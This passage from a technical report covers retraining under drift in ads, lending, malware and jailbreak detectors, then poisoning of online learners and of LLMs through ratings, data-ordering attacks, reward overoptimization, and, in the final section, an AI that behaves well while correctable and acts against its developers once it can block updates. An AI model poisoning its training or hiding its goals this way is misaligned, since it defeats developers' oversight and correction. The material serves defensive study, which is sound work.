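LinkedIn still retrains everything offline at intervals. Offline training also picks up clicks that arrived too late for the online update. The retrained coefficients are several hours old by the time they are ready, so the system runs the last few hours of data through the online update again before using them.

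Ramanath and colleagues replayed several weeks of logged ad clicks in time order to measure the value of fresh data. They compared Lambda Learner with a frozen model and with models retrained offline, and varied how long retraining took. Retraining with no delay gave the best AUC, a measure of ranking quality. Lambda Learner came close to it, started to beat offline retraining when the delay reached 8 hours, and was clearly better at 16 and 24 hours. Its advantage therefore came from newer data rather than a better training method. The published graphs don't show absolute AUC values, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

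The team expected errors to build up if online updates continued for too long without a full retraining, because each update approximates the old loss and each approximation builds on the last. But over 72 hours of hourly updates, Lambda Learner showed no significant decline, while the frozen model clearly got worse. Three days is a short test for errors that build up slowly, and the team's proof doesn't rule them out. It shows that the updated model fits all the data so far better than the outdated one, apart from an error term that grows with the cube of the distance the coefficients have moved. The guarantee could therefore fail if the coefficients move far enough.

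In live use, engagement with new advertisers' ads rose by 1.76%, their cost per click fell by 0.55% and revenue rose by 2.59%. Established advertisers gained less. Better predictions may explain only part of these gains. The system shows some ads with uncertain click rates to learn about them, and faster updates shorten this trial and error.

### How often to retrain

A simple calculation shows what a retraining schedule has to balance. Suppose each retraining costs R, and every day of a model's age adds c to the daily cost of its errors. With a new model every T days, the average daily cost is

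R/T + c·T/2

which is smallest at T = √(2R/c). If retraining costs $1,000 and c is $20, the best interval is 10 days, at an average cost of $200 a day. Retraining every 5 days or every 20 days would cost $250 a day, so a rough guess at the interval loses fairly little. If retraining became four times as expensive, the best interval would only double.

The formula assumes that models become outdated at a steady rate. When drift comes in jumps, a fixed schedule wastes money in quiet periods and reacts late to sudden changes. An alternative is to decide at each step whether to retrain. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) cites work by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis that weighs the cost of keeping an outdated model against the cost of a new one, and adds the goal of keeping the model's reliability steady from year to year.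 A bank whose risk scores suddenly shift may need its risk committee and regulators to approve new lending thresholds, even if the new scores are better on average.

The test used 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018, and the task was to predict default. The triggered policy compares each year's applicants with those of recent years. If the difference is small, it does nothing. If the difference is moderate and the predicted probabilities have become inaccurate, it recalibrates, which adjusts the probabilities without changing the ranking of borrowers. If the difference is large, it retrains the model on the last few years of loans.

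The table gives averages for 2010 to 2018. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual default rates. Fluctuation is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error. The costs are assumed to be 5 units per retraining and 1 per recalibration.

| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Fluctuation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 60.8% | 3.5 points | 3.2 points | 0 |
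| Recalibrated every year | 60.8% | 2.6 points | 4.2 points | 9 |
| Retrained every year | 66.1% | 2.5 points | 3.1 points | 45 |
| Triggered | 64.1% | 3.2 points | 2.9 points | 12 |

The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years. It achieved about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at roughly a quarter of the cost. That is useful where retraining is expensive, but the evidence that triggering makes a model steadier is weak. The 95% intervals for fluctuation overlap almost completely, at 2.6 to 6.9 points for the triggered policy and 2.8 to 6.6 for yearly retraining. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the trigger's thresholds by comparing 23 versions of the policy on the same nine years. Another version, with one fewer recalibration, had a lower calibration error (2.6 points) but fluctuated more (3.5 points), so a steadier model can be less accurate.

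In the experiment, each year's outcomes are also known before the next year's decisions. Borrowers can take years to repay or default, so a real lender would have had to retrain on older or incomplete records.

### How shuffled data flatter malware detectors

Unlike advertisers and borrowers, people who write malware (malicious software) have a general reason to make a classifier fail. According to *Trident* (2026), these writers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. They can then alter a program until the tools miss it.

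Published results long suggested that detectors coped well. Many studies report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged programs that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious programs that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that unrealistic tests had inflated published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detection. In an extended version, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested two detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The first, Drebin, is a linear classifier. The second, DeepDrebin, is a neural network that uses the same features, such as the permissions an app requests.

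The malware classifiers Drebin and DeepDrebin had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84 when trained on a random nine-tenths of the apps and tested on the rest. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to 2018, their scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36.

Shuffling helps so much because malware comes in families of closely related programs. Suppose a new family of 100 variants appears in 2016. A random split puts about 90 of them in the training set, so the detector can easily recognize the rest. A detector trained in 2014 would have had no examples of the family.

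The shuffled test in effect measures a hindsight model, because the training data include apps from after the test examples. The second detector has no future data and is also never updated, so the fall from 0.85 to 0.47 has two causes. Kan and colleagues' results help to separate them. Drebin averaged 0.79 over the 48 test months when they retrained it every month on all the apps so far, and 0.50 when they left it frozen. Most of the gap between the shuffled and frozen scores therefore seems to come from the frozen model's age, and a smaller part from the shuffled model's access to future data. This split is approximate because the shuffled score isn't a monthly average.

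A test can also be distorted if the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, because a detector can then separate them by looking for recently introduced Android functions, without learning anything about malware. An unrealistic proportion of malware can distort the results too. Suppose a detector flags 80% of malicious apps and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 malicious and 18 harmless apps, for a precision of 82% and an F1 of 0.81. If 900 are malicious, its precision rises to 99.7% and its F1 to 0.89. Kan and colleagues therefore require training data to come before test data, both classes to come from the same period, and the test set to have a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

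Their labels still make the task somewhat easier than real use because they leave out ambiguous apps. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. An app counts as malicious if at least four programs flag it and harmless if none do, and it is left out if one to three do.

Under these rules, the frozen Drebin's average F1 was 0.72 in the first test year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. DeepDrebin did slightly better in the second year but not over the whole period, so a neural network gave no lasting protection against drift.

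Other kinds of file change more slowly. In the same study, a detector for malicious PDF files kept an average F1 of 0.97 for ten weeks. A Windows detector averaged 0.80 over 21 months, with its main drop in January 2018, when the dataset's makers deliberately began including malware that was harder to detect. *EMBER2024* (2025), which introduced a newer collection of Windows, Android and other files, found that its detectors remained accurate on files that first appeared 1 to 12 weeks after the training data. A detector can evidently stay accurate for a few months without an update, at least on typical files, even if it fails over several years.

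### Choosing which files to label

Retraining a malware detector requires analysts to examine new files, which usually costs far more than the computation. Kan and colleagues compared full monthly retraining with selective labeling, where analysts label only the files whose classification is least certain. The table gives the average F1 over 48 months.

| Share of new apps labeled each month | Total labels | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
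|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labeling 1% of the apps gave nearly half the benefit of labeling all of them. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. At that rate, each month's labeling takes about half a day under the 1% policy, about five days under the 10% policy, and 52 days under full labeling.

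Manual review helps less if the detector doesn't learn from it. In another test, a frozen DeepDrebin detector set aside 35,127 doubtful apps for manual review and reached an F1 of 0.61 on the rest, whereas retraining on 20,127 labels had given 0.75.

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, tested more ways of choosing files, on both Android and Windows. BADGE, which looks for files that would change the model substantially and differ from each other, was the best overall. They also tried self-training, which uses the detector's own confident predictions as labels. The table gives F1 scores for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless files.

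| Labels added at each update | Android | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 66.3% |
| Detector's own labels for 10% of files | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Detector's own labels for 80% of files | 75.0% | 56.1% |
| Analysts' labels for a random 10% | 81.4% | 86.5% |
| Analysts' labels for 10% chosen by BADGE | 84.4% | 90.3% |
| Analysts' labels for all files | 86.1% | 91.4% |

On Windows, even a random 10% of the labels recovered four-fifths of the loss. The frozen Windows detector had trained on only one month of files, so part of the benefit probably came from having more data of any age. The choice of files mattered more for the Android detector, which started with several years of apps. The stated dates of its training data (2017 to 2021) and test data (2020 to mid-2022) overlap. Unless this is a misprint, the overlap gave the frozen Android detector an unrealistic advantage.

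Self-training made both detectors worse. At this threshold, the frozen detectors missed 28% of Android malware and 43% of Windows malware. When missed malware enters the training data labeled "harmless", the next detector learns to miss similar programs. Adding some of the detector's own labels helped once analysts had labeled a few files. Minnei and colleagues found this combination most useful when analysts could label less than 2% of the files. When analysts could label more, the detector's own labels added little.

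A different way to save effort is to retrain only when the files have changed. The usual drift alarms monitor the error rate, but correct labels for malware typically arrive after a significant delay, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested alarms that need no labels. One of them works as follows:

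1. Fit a model of what typical files look like to a batch of 50 files.
2. Compute the ratio of unusual to typical files in the next batch.
3. If the ratio has changed by more than a set threshold, retrain the classifier and refit the model of typical files.

With these alarms, classifiers needed fewer retrainings and were about as accurate as those retrained at every batch. The task was easier than real detection because the classifiers only had to tell one family of Android malware from another. The design also favors frequent retraining. For each batch, Berruz Chungata and colleagues tried up to 100 settings and kept the one that did best on that batch's 40 test examples. A classifier retrained at every batch was therefore always scored on the same examples used to choose its settings, while the frozen classifier had this advantage only on the first batch. They describe the scores as upper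 bounds, but the lead of retraining over the frozen model may also be inflated.

Incremental updates can reduce the computation needed for each retraining. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes one such method, MADAR, which updates a detector on new files while replaying a mix of typical and outlying old ones. A random selection of old files might contain few examples of small malware families, so the detector could lose its ability to recognize them.

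### Jailbreak detectors that label their own training data

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around this training. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its defenses can be months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate classifier that checks prompts before they reach the model is easier to update.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for measuring how the performance of such classifiers changes over time. It has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from logged conversations with a chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from dated posts on internet forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers drew the other 3,000 from archived copies of a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks.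 They sampled ten per day, half the time favoring those with the most votes and half the time favoring those gaining votes fastest. They then combined each jailbreak with a different harmful request, unless it already contained one.

Most of the jailbreaks' dates therefore come from a simulation of how popularity spreads. The 3,000 daily samples also use only 76 templates, about 40 samples per template. After a template first appears, the detector mostly has to recognize the same text with a new request attached.

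The detector was a language model with three billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify prompts. When Piet and colleagues trained it on the first month of data and then froze it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They compared this with retraining it every week on all the data so far, using labels for the new prompts that came either from people or from the previous week's detector, without human checks.

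With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the frozen detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while both retrained detectors caught 99.7%. Self-training cut missed jailbreaks from about 42 to 3 in every 1,000, with no human labels after the first month.

The benefit depended on a good start and on full retraining. The next table gives the share of jailbreaks caught when the detector flags 1% of harmless prompts. Apart from the first row, each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

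| Set-up | Frozen | Human labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month labeled, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| First week labeled, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| First week labeled, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| First month labeled, smaller language model | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| First month labeled, only a new last layer trained | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

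Every version trained with human labels caught nearly all jailbreaks. When the detector was retrained on its own labels, it did worse than its frozen version in three of the five set-ups. Retraining on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about also lowered the result, from 99.8% to 97.8%. Concentrating on uncertain examples is useful when analysts supply correct labels, but the detector's own labels are least reliable on those examples.

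Self-training probably worked here and failed for malware because the first jailbreak detector was already accurate. At the same rate of false alarms, the frozen jailbreak detector missed 2% of attacks, compared with 28% and 43% for the malware detectors, so its labels contained far fewer errors. The attacks also changed slowly. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't adapt to it. An attacker who did know could send prompts designed to corrupt its training data.

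Self-training gave little protection against unfamiliar attacks. When tested on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset, the self-trained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, counting only jailbreaks that led to harmful replies.

They therefore built a second system, called active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does to a language model. When a reply looks harmful, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and combines it with ten other harmful requests. It classifies the prompt as a jailbreak if the new replies contain at least five different types of harm. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks of the two unfamiliar kinds. On the main dataset, it was less accurate than the self-trained detector, catching 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies at the same 1% false alarm rate. Its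 accuracy stayed constant over the ten months because it needs no training on past jailbreaks.

### What operational records leave out

In a deployed system, the classifier's decisions often determine which examples get labels. LinkedIn finds out whether a member would click an ad only if it shows the ad. The loan data include only loans that lenders granted, so they contain no outcomes for rejected applicants. A security team may examine only the files or prompts that its detector flags. If 1,000 attacks arrive in a month and the detector flags 900, the team records 900 detections and no misses. If another 1,000 arrive the next month and the detector flags only 700, the team can't tell from its records whether the detector missed more attacks or fewer attacks arrived.

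Live systems also change in several ways at once. Along with introducing faster updates, LinkedIn's engineers began recording the exact feature values behind each prediction, which removed mismatches between the training data and the live data. That change alone could have improved the model. Ramanath and colleagues give no margins of error for the live gains and don't describe the comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from faster updates. Randomly assigning users to the old and new update schedules, with everything else the same, would isolate the effect of faster updates.

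Even a randomized trial compares only systems that someone ran. A hindsight model trained on LinkedIn's logs might have chosen different ads, and nobody knows whether members would have clicked them. Researchers can make hindsight comparisons with an archive of malware, because the files are the same whichever detector is tested. But using the same files is also a weakness, because malware writers designed them to get past the antivirus products of their time. If those writers could have tested their programs against Drebin, a frozen Drebin's performance might have declined faster than it did in the experiments.

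Checking a random sample of everything, including what the detector let through, would remove the bias in the labels, but the sample has to be very large when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the detector misses 1% of them, only one prompt in 100,000 is a missed jailbreak. Reviewers who read 10,000 random prompts would have about a 90% chance of finding no missed jailbreaks. A second detector that works differently can narrow the search. In the jailbreak experiments, 57% of the attacks that the self-trained detector missed had produced a harmful reply, and active monitoring caught three-quarters of those.

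## When attackers or the model itself shape the training data

A spammer can get past a frozen filter only by rewording the spam. If the filter keeps learning from users' reports, the spammer can also file false reports to change how it treats everyone's mail. Researchers call this data poisoning. Attackers can poison a frozen model's training data too, but only before deployment, when developers can inspect the dataset and test the finished model. A model that keeps learning takes in new data for as long as it runs, and developers often have little time to check an example before the model trains on it. Even without an attacker, a model can change its own future training data, because people act on its predictions.

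### Poisoning an online learner

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studied linear classifiers that learned from streams of 400 examples by online gradient descent. The tasks included telling spam from legitimate mail and sandals from boots. The attacker could alter a limited number of examples, but only within the normal range of values. In some tests the attacker tried to make the final classifier inaccurate, and in others to make the classifiers inaccurate throughout the stream.

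Attacks that took the order of the stream into account did more harm than flipping labels or using an attack designed for offline training. The final classifier was easier to damage than the whole series of classifiers produced during training. Learners whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that this is because a few early examples largely determine such a classifier. For example, if the learning rate is proportional to 1/t and all the gradients are equally large, the first 20 of 400 updates account for 55% of the total movement of the weights, compared with 5% at a constant rate. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore suggest predicting with an average of many recent models, so that the predictions don't depend on a few examples, but they didn't test this defense.

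Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance, but this knowledge doesn't seem to be essential. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, found nearly optimal attacks for an attacker who knows neither the future examples nor the distribution they come from. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, examined four standard defenses and found that how well they work against a realistic attacker depends on how easy the classification problem is.

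### Telling poisoning from drift

A learner that adapts to drift has to rely on new data that conflict with the old, and poisoned data conflict with the old data too. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) studied a learner that receives a series of tasks and fits each one with a penalty for moving away from the previous model. They worked out when its error is sure to shrink to zero as the number of tasks grows, despite the poisoning.

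| Tasks poisoned | Size of each attack | Kind of attack | Guarantee possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Pushes in a consistent direction | No |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Any | No |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Any | Yes |
| A constant share | Limited | Noise that averages to zero | Yes |

A learner that estimates a single number by averaging its tasks illustrates most of the table. Suppose the true value is 0 and each poisoned task gives a value of 1. If the attacker poisons one task in ten, the estimate settles at 0.1 however long the stream runs. If the attacker poisons only ten tasks in total, the error falls to 0.01 after 1,000 tasks. Noise that averages to zero also cancels out, as long as it isn't too large. A single poisoned task with a value of 1,000 would still shift the average of 1,000 tasks by 1, so the learner has to detect rare but very large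 attacks.

Hu and Duan's detector compares the two latest updates and removes the influence of everything before them. If the result is far above its recent average, the system discards both updates and returns to the earlier model. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, dividing each into 100 tasks and poisoning ten at random. The detector found every attack, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner. The undefended CIFAR-100 learner's accuracy showed no clear sign of the attacks, so monitoring accuracy alone could have missed them.

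Replay helped against rare attacks because the stored examples were clean and counteracted the poisoned ones. When attacks were frequent, a replay method did much worse than methods that penalize changes to the model.

The guarantees assume that one rule fits every clean task, so they don't cover concept shift. The detector relies on neighboring tasks having similar solutions, so it would probably reject a sudden but real change as an attack. If the change were permanent, a strict detector could keep the model out of date. The detector could also make the opposite mistake and accept an attack that imitates gradual drift. Hu and Duan's negative result comes from this problem, because frequent attacks in a consistent direction can look statistically the same as a real change.

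Language models that learn from their users' ratings are vulnerable in a similar way. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who can write prompts and rate the answers but can't write the answers or touch the training data. They found that a few hundred interactions could be enough to make a model repeat false claims or write insecure code for other users. To measure the upper limit of such an attack, they also inserted poisoned examples directly into the training data. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only that test wouldn't notice the attack.

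Poisoned examples made up a tenth of the training data in that test, which is far more than one person's share of the ratings at a large service. But Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If so, a larger user base would offer less protection than it seems to. There is little research on other updated systems. *Online AutoML* (2026), which tests a defense for networks of connected devices, describes the poisoning of automated online learning systems as sparsely studied.

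### Harm from reordering clean data

An attacker can also do damage without altering any example. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, changed only the order in which a network received its training data. The theory of gradient descent assumes random order, but developers rarely check that the order really is random. For one pass through N batches with a small learning rate η,

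final weights ≈ starting weights − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k

Here g_j is the gradient on batch j at the starting weights, and H_j describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same for any order of the batches, but the second depends on the order because it includes only pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. In the two-example stream used earlier to explain forgetting, reversing the order changed which example the model got wrong.

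The table gives test accuracy on two image datasets and on AG News, a set of news articles labeled by topic. The ranges cover four ways of choosing the order, and each figure comes from the network's best point during training.

| Training order | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91% | 76% | 91% |
| Whole batches reordered | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Examples regrouped into different batches | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

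Reordering whole batches did little or no harm on the news articles. Regrouping the examples into different batches did much more damage, because each batch could then be quite unlike the dataset as a whole. On the image datasets, even the low accuracies in the last row come from the first pass, when the attacker was only observing the data. After that, the networks did little better than guessing. As with warm starts, the damage can be invisible in training accuracy. The CIFAR-100 networks trained with reordered batches classified every training image correctly.

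These attacks require control of the software or hardware that feeds data to the network. Developers who train offline can defend against them by shuffling the data on a machine they trust. An online learner takes examples in the order they arrive, so anyone who can influence arrival times has some control over that order. However, Shumailov and colleagues reordered the whole dataset over many passes, so we can't infer from their results how much harm an outsider could do by timing a few submissions.

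*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited attack that chose only the first 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits and left the others in normal order. After five passes, accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 95.9% without the attack. With one run per condition, a difference this small could be partly due to chance. Adding 200 artificial examples to a properly shuffled dataset did more harm, lowering accuracy to 86–88% in most tests.

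### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions "performative". They write D(θ) for the distribution of examples that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Unlike ordinary drift, this change in the data depends on which model is deployed.

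This gives two different meanings to the claim that a model fits its data well:

- A **stable** model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data gives the same model back.
- The **best** model has the lowest loss when every candidate is tested on the data that the candidate itself would produce.

Repeated retraining can converge to the stable model without reaching the best one. In an example adapted from theirs, a lender has two groups of borrowers of equal size. If predictions had no effect, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would miss a payment. The model predicts a missed-payment rate of 0.5 + θ for group A and 0.5 − θ for group B. Higher predictions lead to higher interest rates, so the actual missed-payment rates are 0.7 + 0.2θ for group A and 0.3 − 0.2θ for group B.

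A model fitted to the current data gets the parameter

θ_new = 0.2 + 0.2θ

Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to 0.25. But the average squared error of a deployed model is

0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

which is lowest at θ = 1/3.

| Model | θ | Prediction for group A | Actual rate in group A | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of training | 0.20 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
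| Stable | 0.25 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Best | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The best model exaggerates the difference between the groups. This pushes the actual rates further from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict and lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it. If the lender deployed this model and then retrained on the results, θ would drop to 0.27 and return to 0.25 over the following rounds. The model is best only in terms of the lender's prediction error, and Group A misses more payments under it than under the stable model.

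Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let ε be the most the distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit, γ the minimum curvature of the loss, and β a bound on how fast its gradient can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges whenever ε < γ/β. The stable and best models are also close together if ε is small. The result covers loan applicants who change their records to suit each new model, provided they respond weakly enough.

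If the response is too strong, or the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, retraining can fail to converge. A stable model may not even exist. Suppose an app forecasts the probability of a traffic jam on a road. If the forecast is above 1/2, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear; otherwise, they take it and a jam forms. A model retrained on only the latest outcome would alternate between 0 and 1 forever and be wrong every time.

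Sharp responses like this occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can considerably change a student's chance of graduating.

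A developer can guarantee stability without assuming anything about how people respond, by deploying a model picked at random from the series that an online learner has produced. If the learner's regret over T steps is R, no single model could beat this mixture by more than R/T on the data the mixture produces.

In the traffic example, a model that forecasts the average of all past outcomes has low regret. If its first forecast is 0, its later forecasts are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2. Its squared error falls toward 1/4, the best any fixed forecast can achieve, while the model trained on the latest outcome has an error of 1 every time. Keeping old data helps here because the latest outcome mostly reflects the latest forecast.

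Low regret is a weaker guarantee than usual when predictions change outcomes, because regret compares models on the examples that the deployed models produced, and another model would have produced different examples. In the lending example, the stable model has no regret on its own data, yet the lender could do better by deploying a different model.

### Reward models and the answers they shape

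Developers of language models often train a reward model, which is a classifier of preferred answers. It gives each answer a score R, and the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a)))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to pairs of answers that people have compared, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's scores therefore change the inputs it later receives. As the language model improves, it writes answers unlike those in the comparisons, and the reward model may overrate some of them. Continued training then raises the scores while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

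"Online" has a narrower meaning in this field than in the rest of this report. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) started both kinds of training from the same fixed set of comparisons. The offline method trained the language model directly on these comparisons. In the online method, the language model wrote new answers throughout training, and a preference model fitted to the same comparisons chose between those answers. Neither method used new human judgments.

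Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training on four tasks at equal distances from the starting model, using KL divergence, a measure of how much a model's answer probabilities have changed. A separate preference model judged the answers in place of humans. With both methods, the answers improved at first and then got worse. The online method usually gave better answers at the same distance, and its peak quality was higher on all four tasks. It also used more computation, which the comparison didn't control for.

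The offline models were better than the online ones at recognizing which of two stored answers people preferred, but they wrote worse answers. Accuracy on a fixed test set was therefore a poor guide to the quality of new answers. Tang and colleagues found that neither the variety nor the quality of the stored answers could explain the gap, and larger models didn't remove it. The offline method improved when they replaced the stored answers with ones closer to what the starting model would write. Training on the kind of answers the model currently produces therefore seems to help, even if the judgments come from old data.

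Fresh answers don't correct a reward model's errors, though. For that, developers need new judgments. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the whole process four times. In each round, the latest language model answered 1,000 prompts, a much larger reward model acted as the human judge, and they trained a new reward model on the results. They compared three ways of using the judgments:

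- Pooling the data from all rounds worked best.
- Using a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's data, worked less well.
- Using only the latest round was slightly worse than the sample.

All three were much better than a single round, in which answer quality collapsed when training went on too long. The benefit of pooling probably came mostly from having more data, because the mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone. The simulated judge never changed its preferences, so every old judgment stayed correct. If people's preferences shifted between rounds, pooling could preserve outdated judgments, as it did in the artificial sequences where labels changed late.

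Wolf and colleagues also found that the most reliable starting point for each round of language-model training was the original model. Training that continued from the previous round's model often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. This resembles the warm-start experiments in which a bad first round did lasting damage. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. The language model had only 410 million parameters, so larger systems may behave differently.

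### Can training during deployment keep an AI system safe?

Repeated retraining can correct errors that appear only after a model is in use. Some AI safety researchers have asked whether this could keep a powerful AI system behaving as its developers intend. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano considers settings where any small number of decisions matters little. If the inputs change, the system may make bad decisions for a while, but it adapts as developers keep training it on the new data. The total harm in the meantime is small as long as each bad decision does little harm.

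Christiano makes this precise with a goal that resembles a regret bound. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before the system can learn from new data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to stay close to the results of a system that always acts as intended:

total loss compared with that system ≤ constant · ρ · k · √T

With a constant of 1, k = 10 and a million decisions, the bound is 10,000ρ, or 1% of the largest possible loss. For 100 million decisions, it is 0.1%. If learning takes 1,000 decisions instead of 10, the bound for a million decisions is 1,000,000ρ, which is the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

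Gradient descent satisfies such a bound for convex losses and a fixed comparison model. There is no proof for neural networks, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly. In studies of loss of plasticity, small networks trained on very long streams adapted more and more slowly, which counts against this expectation in that setting. The average loss may never reach zero if the right behavior keeps changing, as in the theory of gradual drift.

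The argument also requires a training signal that identifies bad decisions. Christiano acknowledges that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small steps, none of which people understand well enough to correct. Each decision would do little harm on its own, but further training wouldn't help. Poisoned feedback would create a similar problem, because the updates would train the system to make errors.

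The researcher Evan Hubinger argues that online training does little to prevent catastrophic errors. At step n, the system has to act on something new after learning from steps 1 to n − 1, just as a model trained on those steps and then deployed would. A later update can correct later decisions, but a catastrophe is by definition irreversible. Online training may be more dangerous than ordinary training, which usually happens in a closed environment where mistakes do no harm.

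Suppose a dangerous kind of situation arises once in 100,000 decisions on average, and a system handles it badly until it has trained on one example. Over a million decisions, a frozen system makes about ten such errors. A system that retrains every 1,000 decisions makes about one, because the situation is unlikely to recur before the next update. If each error costs $10,000, retraining saves about $90,000. But if the first error is irreversible, retraining doesn't help, because both systems will almost certainly make that error within the million decisions.

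Christiano doesn't dispute this. The low-stakes assumption excludes irreversible errors and AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources. Christiano presents the low-stakes case as a simpler problem to solve first. The two positions are therefore largely compatible, and much depends on how often real errors come with a warning.

Suppose one in 100 of these errors is irreversible and the other 99 are near misses that developers notice. The frozen system has about a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm over the million decisions. The retrained system has about a 1% chance, because its first error is almost always a near miss that it learns from. Continued training can therefore reduce the risk of a catastrophe if milder errors of the same kind usually come first and the system generalizes from them correctly.

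That calculation assumes that chance determines which error comes first. An attacker could instead wait for an opportunity to do irreversible damage and strike without warning. An AI system whose goals differ from its developers' could do the same, behaving well while updates could still correct it and acting differently once it could block them. Developers would then have no near misses to train on. They would have to prevent the first error by other means, such as testing the system in a closed environment or requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions.
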